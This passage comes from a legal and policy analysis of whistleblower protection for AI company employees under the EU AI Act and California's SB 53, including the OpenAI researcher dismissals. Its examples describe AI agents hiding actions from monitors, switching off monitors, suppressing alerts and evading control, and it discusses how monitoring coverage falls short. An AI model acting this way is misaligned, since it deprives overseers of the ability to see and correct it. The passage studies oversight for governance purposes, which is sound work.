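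Even if the Act applies to an internal system, a company that uses the system unsafely breaches the Act only if it violates one of its duties, and few of those duties cover a system that writes code for its own developer. The Act's strictest rules for systems, which the Omnibus has postponed, concern high-risk uses, most of which have nothing to do with AI research. The duties most relevant to the dangers of internal use apply to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce large-scale risks such as loss of control, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft.

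A company could argue that it owes these duties only once it releases a model. Article 2(1) refers to putting systems into service, but for general-purpose models it refers only to placing them on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

#### What Recital 97 adds and takes away

The main answer to this argument comes from Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act. Under the recital, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Pistillo concludes that this brings most general-purpose models that companies use internally under the Act, because a model can do little useful work until it is part of a system, and Kwon and Casper conclude the same. Pistillo adds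 that the opposite reading would have an odd result, because the Act would cover a company's simpler internal tools but exempt its most capable ones.

But Recital 97 also states that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for offering a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. This exception is the strongest argument against coverage. Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote, and Kwon and Casper don't discuss it, so their conclusion that most internal models are covered is less secure than it looks.

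The exception applies only if both conditions hold, so its effect depends on what the model is doing:

- A model that ranks job applicants or analyses users' private messages affects people's rights, so the exception doesn't apply.
- A model that writes most of the code for the company's next commercial model is probably essential for offering that product. The company could object that its engineers would manage without it, only more slowly. That would be hard for Anthropic to argue when, by its own account, Claude writes more than 80% of the code it merges.
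- A model that explores research ideas which may never become part of a product could well fall under the exception, even if it has access to the company's whole computing cluster.

This test doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is. An agent that deceives its monitors might be exempt because its work isn't commercially important, while a harmless agent that helps build a product is covered.

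Commission guidelines offer some support for coverage. According to Pistillo, they give a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. But this example presumably must be read with the exception, so it probably doesn't cover every internal process.

A company might also challenge Recital 97. Pistillo cites decisions of the EU's Court of Justice that allow a recital to explain a law's articles but not to override them. The company could argue that a model used only internally isn't "on the market" in any ordinary sense, despite the recital. An employee could answer that the recital only explains what the Act means by the phrase. If the company won, it would hardly need the exception for internal processes.

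#### Research and development

Two further exemptions concern research. The first, Article 2(6), covers models and systems that a company has specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and Pistillo concludes, as do Kwon and Casper, that a model which speeds up the development of commercial models isn't exempt. A broader reading could exempt most of what AI companies do internally. A general-purpose model also rarely has a *sole* purpose, since the same model might be used to write code and draft contracts.

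Pistillo borrows from the EU's rules on chemicals to decide what counts as scientific. Those rules treat experiments in controlled conditions and small quantities more leniently than work on a product. By that standard, a small model that researchers deliberately train to deceive them, so that they can study deception, would count as scientific, but a system that makes the company's chips run more efficiently would not. Pistillo admits that the comparison has limits. Some scientific research takes place on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and the EU's data protection rules define research more broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. A company could cite those rules instead.

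Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads the exemption as covering only the period before any use, internal or external, so it would end once engineers rely on the model.

It may be hard to say when that happens. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's statement that it deployed several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for "provisional internal use and evaluation" late in training, and that use broadened over time. Kwon and Casper say more generally that a model can pass gradually from experiment to everyday work without a clear moment of deployment. A company that wanted to avoid the Act could keep calling this testing long after its engineers had come to depend on the model.

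Unsafe use before a release can also be a breach because providers of models that the Act covers must assess and reduce serious risks throughout the model's life, including during development. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. If a company ran a model carelessly for that long and then put it on the EU market, an employee could report that the company had neglected this duty. She might also be able to report before the release, since the directive covers breaches that are very likely to happen. This wouldn't help her if the company intended to use the model only internally.

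#### What an employee can reasonably believe

The AI Act probably covers a model that people in the EU use to develop or run the company's products. It is much less likely to cover one used only for exploratory research. Koivula and Koch write that it is unclear whether someone who reports a risk that comes only from internal use would be protected.

They may be too cautious here. The employee needs only reasonable grounds for her belief about the law, even if it turns out to be wrong. As long as two published analyses conclude that the Act covers most internal use, and no court has ruled otherwise, it is hard to call an employee who agrees with them unreasonable. If a court or the Commission clearly rejected that view, later whistleblowers would find it much harder to show that they had reasonable grounds.

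The uncertainty would hinder the investigation more than it would weaken the employee's protection. The AI Office can act only against a breach, so a company could accept that the employee deserved protection and still refuse to hand over information about the model.

Employees would also have to recognise a breach. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January, then gives it access to a new tool every week and trains it further on the company's codebase. Under the code of practice, the company must reassess the risk when the model's capabilities change materially, but Kwon and Casper observe that the company itself judges what is material. It might treat every change as minor even if the model can do far more by June than it could in January. An engineer who had watched the changes accumulate could give the AI Office evidence that the company's documents leave out. But unlike a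 California developer that breaks its own framework, a company that departs from the EU code hasn't automatically broken the law, because the code is only one way of complying with the AI Act.

### An engineer in San Francisco and a contractor in Dublin

Suppose a California company with an office in Dublin runs an unreleased coding model on servers in Oregon. An engineer in San Francisco and a self-employed contractor in Dublin both use it to write software for the company's next product. Each notices that the model has been hiding some of its actions from the monitoring system, and that managers have known for weeks and done nothing. Both report this to the AI Office.

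The contractor has a good claim to protection if his contract is under Irish law. The directive covers contractors, and he has reasonable grounds to believe the company has failed to manage a serious risk. Because the model helps to build a product, the exception for purely internal processes probably doesn't apply. If Irish whistleblower law doesn't yet fully reflect the AI Act, he may be able to argue instead that someone's health or safety was in danger, which Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act also covers, but he would need evidence that the hidden actions endangered somebody.

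The engineer can use the same tool, and the AI Office should treat her report just as seriously. But AIWI says that people in California who use it get no EU protection against retaliation, because EU law doesn't govern their contracts. California's protections don't clearly help her either, because they concern breaches of American law and warnings to American authorities. She would be safer if she also reported to the attorney general and could identify a breach of SB 53. AIWI says the US Securities and Exchange Commission might also protect her, but only if her information shows that the company misled its shareholders and she follows a separate procedure.

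If she gave her evidence to the contractor and he reported it, the directive would protect him, but she would still have to rely on American law if the company traced the evidence back to her.

Moving to another country can change whether someone is protected. Koivula and Koch say that someone who works outside the EU under an EU employment contract is protected, so an engineer hired by the Dublin office and sent to San Francisco could be covered. They also think that someone in the EU with a non-EU contract is covered when reporting a breach of EU law. But AIWI refers only to people with contracts under EU law, so an engineer who moved from San Francisco to Dublin on her old contract can't be sure she is protected.

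Under Article 2(1), the AI Act's scope depends on where companies and users are and where people use a system or its output, so the servers' location in Oregon doesn't matter by itself. When the contractor opens the model in Dublin, he is using it in the EU. Even if he only received code that the model had written in California, the model's output would be in use in the EU.

It would matter much more if the company restricted the model and everything it produced to its American staff. The contractor might still hear about the model's behaviour in a meeting, but he would have to explain how a system that nobody used in the EU could break EU law. He might be able to point to the company's plans to sell the model in Europe, but without such plans his case would be weak. A company can therefore reduce its exposure to the AI Act by keeping its most sensitive models away from its European offices.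 The people whom EU law protects best would then also have less to report.

### California and the EU compared

EU law protects more people than California's law does and gives them more places to report. But California's law is clearer on internal use, and most engineers who work with unreleased models at the leading American companies probably have contracts in California.

| | California | EU |
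|---|---|---|
| People | Employees only. If no law has been broken, only covered employees who warn of a catastrophic risk. | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, suppliers, applicants and former staff. Also helpers, colleagues and relatives. |
| Subject matter | Violations of any federal, state or local law, including SB 53, and catastrophic risks. SB 53 expressly covers internal use. | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws, with no minimum harm. It is unclear how much internal use the AI Act covers. |
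| Recipients | Managers and certain colleagues. Any government agency for a violation, but only the attorney general or a federal authority for a catastrophic risk. | The company's internal channel, a national authority or the AI Office, in any order. |
| Going public | No protection under SB 53 or section 1102.5. | Protection if an authority has failed to act in time, if the danger is imminent, or if reporting to an authority would be risky or pointless. |

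## How much of a company's internal AI use can an employee see?

The engineer in San Francisco and the contractor in Dublin had both noticed that the model was hiding its actions. Many employees would never get that far. To make a useful report about internal use, a person has to do four things:

1. Get access to the fact, for example by seeing the log in which an agent switches off its monitor.
2. Recognise it as unsafe, and not as an ordinary fault.
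3. Know that it is reportable, and to whom.
4. Hold enough evidence for somebody else to act on it.

By OpenAI's account, nobody at the company could have taken even the first step for about two months after its models got into Australian Medicare data. Where the facts are available, people with different jobs hold different parts of them. The table is a rough guide to who can probably do what.

| | Access to the fact | Recognising the danger | Knowing it is reportable | Holding evidence |
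|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Test results for the models they assess | Yes, it is their job | Likely | Their own test results |
| Security staff | Logs, permissions and alerts from many teams | Better for break-ins than for deception by a model | Likely for a theft of weights, less so for other dangers | Logs |
| Engineers | Their own work with the model | They may take it for a bug | Less likely | Their own sessions and code |
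| Contractors | The task in their contract | Skilled testers can | Uncertain, because the rules differ between countries | Little once the contract ends |
| Executives | Summaries from every team | Only if the summaries mention it | Yes, with lawyers to advise them | Board papers and records of decisions |

Safety researchers are in the best position overall to notice and report a problem, but only with the models they work on. Executives see the most of the company's internal AI use, but they often made the decision that someone else would want to report.

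### What insiders know and outsiders don't

An employee can know that an unreleased model exists, which is the first thing a regulator needs to find out. She may also know how the model performed in tests, whether a manager skipped a review to meet a deadline, and whether the company keeps the commitments in its framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which reproduces a questionnaire for AI companies, lists "discrepancies between public claims and internal practices" as something staff might report. Outsiders rarely see the internal practices they would need to compare with the public claims.

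Some outsiders have heard about missing internal safeguards. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that companies had many times not put such safeguards in place. An employee could add which safeguard was missing, on which model and since when.

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, argues that employees are much better at detecting risks than a regulator would be, because AI develops quickly and few people outside the companies understand the technology or the culture. This is convincing for a regulator who only receives documents, but less so for an outside evaluator with access to the company's models. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal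 models in 2026, for the first assessment of risk from internal use that covered several companies. So METR learned about unreleased models without a whistleblower. But evaluators come only when the company has agreed to it, so they can miss things an employee might witness, such as a manager deciding to skip a test.

### Closed teams

Employees don't necessarily have access to information about their company's internal AI use. OpenAI has used a system called "tenting", in which only people admitted to a project can get information about it. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), tents separated teams' code, data and conversations. Gülen (2025) writes in *OpenAI thinks it's being watched*, drawing on Financial Times reporting, that only designated team members could discuss the o1 model in shared offices while OpenAI was developing it.

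Both articles date from July 2025 and describe one company, which may have changed its rules since. They explain the restrictions as a defence against spying by competitors, particularly the Chinese company DeepSeek, which OpenAI accused of copying its models. Closed teams can still hide dangers from staff, even though that wasn't the purpose. Suppose one team learns that a new model is good at breaking into computer systems, and another learns that the monitor on that model has been failing for a week. Neither fact is very alarming alone. Only someone who knows both can see the danger, and there may be no such person below executive level.

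Researchers who worry about internal use often recommend tighter access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an early study of how to govern internal use, proposes that companies grant access to advanced internal systems according to need and possibly security clearance. Kwon and Casper list limits on who can interact with a model, and monitoring for insider threats, among the protections that a highly capable internal model needs. This advice is reasonable because someone who stole such a model could do great harm with it. But tighter access also means that fewer employees can see how the company uses its models.

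As a partial remedy, Stix and colleagues propose that before a company starts using a system internally, it write a document on the system's capabilities, test results and safety measures, and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. Those staff would then know how the system was supposed to behave and could notice when it behaved differently.

A company also finds it harder to keep a model secret as more employees use it, because those employees know it exists. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that Claude Mythos Preview was "widely used internally" late in its development. A company can still keep employees from seeing the test results, the monitor's alerts and other teams' sessions, which a whistleblower's report would often need.

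Staff also talk to each other across teams and companies. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in September 2026 over the dangers of AI. The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026), which draws on accounts from a dozen employees, reports that people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed his warning afterward in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. One Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Employees of several companies had also met after the attack on Hugging Face, and many agreed that the industry was building AI too fast.

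People still share opinions in these conversations, even when teams are closed. Facts about a particular model are riskier to pass on, and someone who hears them at a dinner has only a rumour, which may not be enough for legal protection.

### Systems that change every day

Even people with access to a company's internal AI systems can lose track of what they have access to. Customers want a stable product, so a company has to settle on a version, test it and describe it before a release. Kwon and Casper point out that nothing forces a company to do this for an internal system. Teams can train a model further on the company's own code, connect it to other models, or split it into variants that develop separately.

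Suppose a safety researcher tests an internal model in March. By June, three teams are running their own versions. One version can start training runs, and another can give instructions to the first. She hasn't tested any of the three and may not know they exist. Each team made small changes that seemed harmless, so nobody had an obvious reason to contact her.

Companies sometimes test a model before letting staff use it widely. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview for dangerous behaviour before doing so. Such a test gives the testers a clear moment to object, but it doesn't cover tools or training the model receives later.

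Charnock and colleagues also expect that, if companies had to report on their internal models, much of the cost would come from first making an inventory of them. This suggests that some companies have no complete list, in which case no employee could give one to a regulator.

### Whether staff know what to report, and where

There is little good evidence on how well employees manage the second and third steps. AIWI runs a service, *Third Opinion*, that puts insiders' questions to independent experts anonymously. AIWI set it up because people at leading AI companies kept asking how to get an expert's view of a worry without revealing confidential information. Some of these people evidently can't tell on their own whether what they have seen is dangerous. But people who contact an organisation for whistleblowers are probably more worried, and perhaps more uncertain, than their colleagues.

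AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* describes interviews with current and former staff, many of whom didn't know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed or how many gave such answers. It published this in mid-2025, before SB 53 took effect.

Developers in California now have to tell covered employees their rights, so safety staff probably know more about those rights than they used to. Engineers may not have learned much, because a notice about catastrophic risk doesn't make it obvious that a skipped review could count as a violation of law.

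Safety researchers point out risks every day, so they may not think of a finding as a "report". Ganz and Koch caution that the law in some US states doesn't consistently protect warnings that people give as part of their normal duties. An employer could argue that a researcher who raised a risk was only doing her job and so isn't protected.

To get better numbers, AIWI and Coventry University set up an anonymous survey for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns staff are aware of, how they evaluate them, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they could use. AIWI has promised a report, but no results seem to be public yet. Participation is voluntary, so the respondents may not be typical of these companies' staff.

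The Information reports that a company it doesn't name sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter while AIWI was campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

A survey by Movchan Agency asked a different question and got much more publicity. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of the AI workers surveyed had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. That figure doesn't show whether they knew the proper channel, and the concerns included accuracy as well as safety. Nearly a quarter also said that their company overstates what its AI can do. If that is right, a fair number of employees compare public claims with what they see at work.

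### Holding enough evidence

A safety researcher has the results of the tests she runs, and an engineer has the record of her own sessions with a model. If the important log belongs to another team, an employee may have to open files that she doesn't need for her work, and a company that watches for leaks can see that she did. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October began with a leak investigation, according to Wall Street Journal reporting described in Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*.

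An employee's precise description of internal documents might be enough for California's attorney general, who can subpoena them, but not for an office that can't compel a company to hand anything over. A vague description would be of little use to either.

### When agents do the work

Training and testing a model used to take many people, each of whom was a possible witness. Agents now do a growing share of that work. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents were running at a time on one platform. It also said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic notes that its own models made these ratings, so the 26% is a rough measure.

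The number of agents matters more than the exact percentage for how much employees can witness. If each task takes an agent an hour, 30,000 agents complete 720,000 tasks a day. If 100 employees did nothing but read the records of these tasks, and each got through 20 a day, they would read fewer than 0.3% of them. An agent might do something dangerous in a task whose record nobody read.

Companies therefore rely on automated monitors to select records for people to review. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI has described monitoring its internal coding agents for signs that they are pursuing goals it didn't intend. Employees mostly see what the monitor flags. OpenAI reported in October that its internal agents could suppress alerts, which would make it look to staff as if nothing had gone wrong.

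Flagged records may also become less informative. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or monitors can check it for signs of what the model is trying to do. OpenAI has said that its newest model's reasoning is harder to monitor. An employee could still use the files an agent changed or the systems it entered to show what it did, but it would be harder to show that it was deceiving anyone. That could weaken reports of the one kind of critical safety incident that requires no harm.

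However, agents usually leave fuller records than people do, since engineers' informal conversations aren't logged. METR was able to reconstruct how hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together because their messages and files still existed. An employee with access to such records and a reason to look at them could prove more than someone who had witnessed a conversation.

Employees without that access can still notice results that don't make sense, changes nobody asked for, or an agent using a system it has no reason to use. They can also learn what the company decides, because managers and engineers still choose how much freedom agents get, whether to wait for a test and how to respond to an alert, and they generally discuss these choices with colleagues. So as companies move to agents, employees lose sight of what the models do faster than they lose sight of what the company does. That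 would change if companies let agents make these decisions too.

### Looking for broken promises

One reply is that an employee only has to notice a broken promise, which she can do without understanding the models. She could know, for example, that the company skipped a review its framework requires, even if she couldn't follow the work of 30,000 agents.

The reply works well for a skipped review or a missed deadline, but less well for a promise like "we monitor our internal agents". To know whether the company keeps that promise, someone has to know how many agents there are, how many the monitor covers and whether it catches anything. In a company with closed teams, perhaps a dozen people know all three. Employees are also limited to checking the promises that the company chose to make. If a danger arises that the company didn't foresee when it wrote its framework, the company may be keeping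 every promise while the danger grows.

Kwon and Casper's more fundamental objection, that whistleblowers reveal failures but not normal operations, is mostly right. An employee could describe normal operations, for example by telling the attorney general that her team lets agents change training code without human review. But she would be describing only one team at one time, and if the practice broke no law and threatened no catastrophe, neither of California's whistleblower provisions would protect her.

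People also get used to gradual change. An engineer who joins in June takes the models' current permissions for granted, although they might have shocked a colleague who left in January. A regulator would need the same figures from the whole company every few months to see a trend like this, and no employee can provide them.

### What companies could report as a matter of routine

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report on their internal models every 90 days, and sooner if their use of them changes significantly. They give priority to the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and to three other questions:

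- Which worrying kinds of behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?

Charnock and colleagues' longer list includes roughly how many employees can use the internal models, how senior they are, and which uses the company forbids. The public would get a summary, while regulators or trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details. They considered asking how many internal deployments are active at once, but left it out as less important. That choice looks questionable now, because comparing that number with the number of people who review the work would give some idea of how much goes unseen.

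Kwon and Casper describe several options without endorsing any of them. Companies could send regulators the test data and methods behind their risk assessments instead of the summaries California receives. Companies could also keep records of every change to an internal system, open them to auditors, and let regulators inspect them periodically. A new assessment could be required when a model reaches a certain capability or takes on a certain kind of task. Kwon and Casper acknowledge the difficulties, which include protecting trade secrets and finding officials with enough expertise to interpret what they receive.

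Either scheme would tell regulators far more about normal operations than employees can. It would do less to uncover misconduct, because a company is unlikely to volunteer that a manager ignored a failed test. Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since regulators could later use the written record against them. That seems optimistic, because OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public within a year, according to the Irish Times, and this gives them a strong reason to look safe.

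Both inspections and employees could catch some false reports. If a company reported that human experts review 90% of the changes to its training pipeline, an engineer whose team reviews almost none could question that figure. She might find that it is correct because other teams review everything. If it isn't, she could report a possible false statement, which she could have spotted without knowing anything about the company's other models.

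## How real is the risk of retaliation, and what does the law do about it?

An engineer who reports that her company gave the state a false figure can lose her job even if the law protects her. Her salary may be the smaller part of the loss, because AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in stages over several years. An engineer who earns $400,000 a year might also be waiting for $1.5 million in shares to vest, and she would normally lose all of those shares if the company dismissed her. At OpenAI or Anthropic, which both plan to sell shares to the public within a year, she might lose them just before they become easy to sell.

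She could also struggle to find similar work. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and a rumour that she leaks secrets could put them off hiring her. Her employer might sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. California law should protect her if the lawsuit is about a protected report, but not if she sent documents to a newspaper.

Most of the public evidence about such losses comes from one company, OpenAI.

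### Exit agreements and dismissals in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human-level ability. The company's terms for departing staff barred them from criticising it (a non-disparagement clause) and let it cancel their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused to sign. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company in future.

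These terms went further than a confidentiality agreement because they covered opinions as well as secrets. A former employee could have broken them by saying that OpenAI neglected safety, even if all her evidence was already public. They also put people's vested shares at risk.

CapEdge reported that by August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced that the company had removed its non-disparagement clauses and the provisions for cancelling vested equity. Two members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan, had made these terms a key issue in a letter to him. But employees still lose their unvested shares if the company dismisses them. SB 53 now forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, but it doesn't clearly forbid a general promise not to criticise a company in public.

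The same month Kokotajlo left, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Both had worked on the team responsible for controlling AI more capable than people. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, but Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it wasn't clear what they had allegedly leaked.

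Aschenbrenner claims that the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI dismissed him for taking security concerns to its board. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, finds this credible. Outsiders can't check either version without the company's records. A similar dispute arose two years later, when OpenAI dismissed three more people.

### The dismissals of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

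*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, describes the work they did on safety and on alignment, which means making models follow human intentions. Korbak had studied why the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models, the Astra class, had become harder to monitor. He was also METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni took part in that investigation too. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

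The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article in Hindustan Times that draws on both sides. Over the summer of 2026, staff at several companies discussed new models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this change. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

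Meanwhile, METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal messaging system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI began to investigate the leak, and its security team called in several employees, including Wang, Korbak and Balesni. The team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous, separate meetings. Korbak writes that a guard took his badge and walked him out.

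The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October. The researchers published their letter on 8 October, and OpenAI replied the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The three each describe a different conversation about the reason:

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
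| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way, through channels OpenAI hadn't approved | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |

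OpenAI's public explanation is broader and vaguer. In a statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), its research leaders wrote that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They denied that the decisions had anything to do with safety concerns and wrote that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising such concerns. Huo reports that the company told NPR each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

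The two sides agree that OpenAI was looking for a leak, that Korbak and Balesni had used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, and that OpenAI hadn't approved Signal for such conversations. But nobody has publicly shown that any of the three gave confidential information to an outsider. All three deny it, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. The researchers also say the article hurt their work, because they were trying to persuade companies to agree on limits on models that are hard to monitor.

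OpenAI's case against Wang also became harder to understand when a spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had no problem with her access to the executive's inbox in itself. OpenAI may object to something Wang did with what she read there, but it hasn't said so publicly, and Wang says she didn't share the sensitive message. The letter mentions a rumour that the three had shared a memo meant for the board, and says OpenAI never raised this with them.

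Remaining employees can't tell from OpenAI's vague explanation of the dismissals which contacts with outsiders could get them fired. The company may have good reasons for saying so little. It may be unable to describe the information without revealing it, or may want to avoid a public fight with former staff. Even thezvi, who is very critical of the dismissals, accepts that it might have legal, ethical and practical reasons.

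On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman about the three people OpenAI had dismissed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside groups, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information.

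The lawmakers' letter asked for answers by 13 November but, unlike a subpoena, didn't legally require them. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply. The three researchers don't appear to have sued OpenAI or announced a settlement by early December. California's lawsuit of 16 November accuses the company of discouraging staff from speaking up, but the researchers aren't parties to it.

### Would SB 53 protect them?

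If one of the researchers sued, a court would first have to decide whether the law covers them and what they said. All three were probably covered employees, even on the narrow reading of that term. Testing whether models deceive people, monitoring their reasoning and writing safety cases are ways of assessing or managing the risk of a critical safety incident.

Their contacts with METR and Greenblatt are different because section 1107.1 doesn't list outside evaluators as recipients, even when the company has invited them in. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak only for how he talked to METR, SB 53 very probably wouldn't help him, however important the conversations were for safety. OpenAI's permission could still help him, because the company would find it harder to argue that he broke its rules by doing a job it had given him.

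What the researchers said inside the company has a better chance of protection. Korbak says he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. Whether section 1107.1 protects such a warning depends on its content:

- A proposal that the whole industry should avoid hard-to-monitor designs is mostly a policy argument, and a court might not find in it a "specific and substantial" danger.
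- A warning that OpenAI could no longer reliably monitor a particular model, and that the model might evade control and carry out a large cyberattack, would be much closer to what the section requires.
- A warning that OpenAI was breaking a monitoring commitment in its own framework would be a report of a legal violation, so section 1102.5 would protect it too.

The text of the warnings isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which of these descriptions fits. Section 1102.5 expressly protects reports that are part of an employee's job, but SB 53's own section doesn't mention them.

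The two OpenAI employees mentioned in the House Democrats' letter could have a stronger claim if the company ever punished them, because they raised a particular practice with people who had the power to change it. According to the letter, which cites the *New York Times*, they warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers say OpenAI didn't mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

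### Proving the reason for a dismissal

Employers rarely admit to retaliation, so the result of a lawsuit often depends on who has to prove the reason for a dismissal. In California, the employee first has to show that her protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company then has to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her for legitimate reasons anyway. This is a higher standard, which requires showing that it's highly probable.

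Suppose a safety researcher tells her manager in May that an internal agent is getting around its controls in a way that could lead to a catastrophe. In July, the company finds that she discussed work on an unapproved messaging app and dismisses her. She produces a message in which the manager complains about her "May memo" while discussing whether to keep her. The message would probably be enough to show that her report contributed to her dismissal.

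The company must now prove that it would have dismissed her for using the app even if she had never complained about safety. It might succeed if it had recently dismissed two people for using the app in the same way and neither had ever raised a safety complaint. If 30 of her colleagues had used the app and received only a reminder of the rules, it would almost certainly fail. Under EU law, which presumes retaliation, the employee has to prove less at the start.

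The reported facts about OpenAI are mixed. In the company's favour, a leak set off the investigation, and its investigators also questioned people other than the three researchers. The three had openly criticised the company before then and kept their jobs. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad that he was allowed to say it.

In the researchers' favour, OpenAI gave them no written explanation, and its public account doesn't match the reasons they say they were given. They also say they followed the norms of the time, when OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. If many of his colleagues used them with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain why it treated the researchers differently. But disappearing messages leave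 no record, so the researchers might struggle to prove that their chats contained no secrets.

### What a successful employee can get

A lawsuit can take years, so California lets employees ask for an injunction before the trial. A judge might order the company to temporarily take back an employee it dismissed. To get this order, the employee needs to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, which is easier than winning the case. Under SB 53, the judge must also consider the chilling effect on other employees, who might become afraid to use their rights. The order remains in force while the company appeals, but it can't stop the company from disciplining the employee for something unrelated.

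An injunction would help less if the company no longer trusted her. The company might restore her salary and let her shares keep vesting but deny her access to unreleased models. Her lawyers could object that this was further retaliation, and the company could answer that it was protecting its secrets. Until the court decided, she would have her job back but couldn't see much of the internal use she had warned about.

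If she wins at trial, she can also recover damages for what she lost. The engineer with a $400,000 salary and $1.5 million in unvested shares could claim up to $1.9 million if she was out of work for a year. Experts could argue at length over the value of shares that aren't yet publicly traded. The court can order the company to pay her legal fees, which should make it easier to find a lawyer. If she loses, she may still owe her lawyers, unless they agreed to be paid only if she won.

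The fine for retaliation is small. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 kept California's existing maximum of $10,000 per violation, while a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each of the law's other violations. Large developers all have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even the smallest takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes.

The gap between the two penalties also gives companies an incentive to silence employees. Suppose a company has failed to report a critical safety incident, and one employee is about to tell the attorney general. The company could be fined $1 million if she does, but at most $10,000 for dismissing her to keep her quiet. It could still be fined for the missing report, but only if someone else revealed it. If the company promised in its framework not to retaliate, that might close part of the gap, because breaking the promise could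 cost up to $1 million.

The threat of a private lawsuit therefore probably deters companies more than the fine does. In the example, the engineer's possible damages are 190 times the maximum fine, not counting the company's legal fees. The Institute also says that damages and injunctions could provide the deterrence that the fine lacks.

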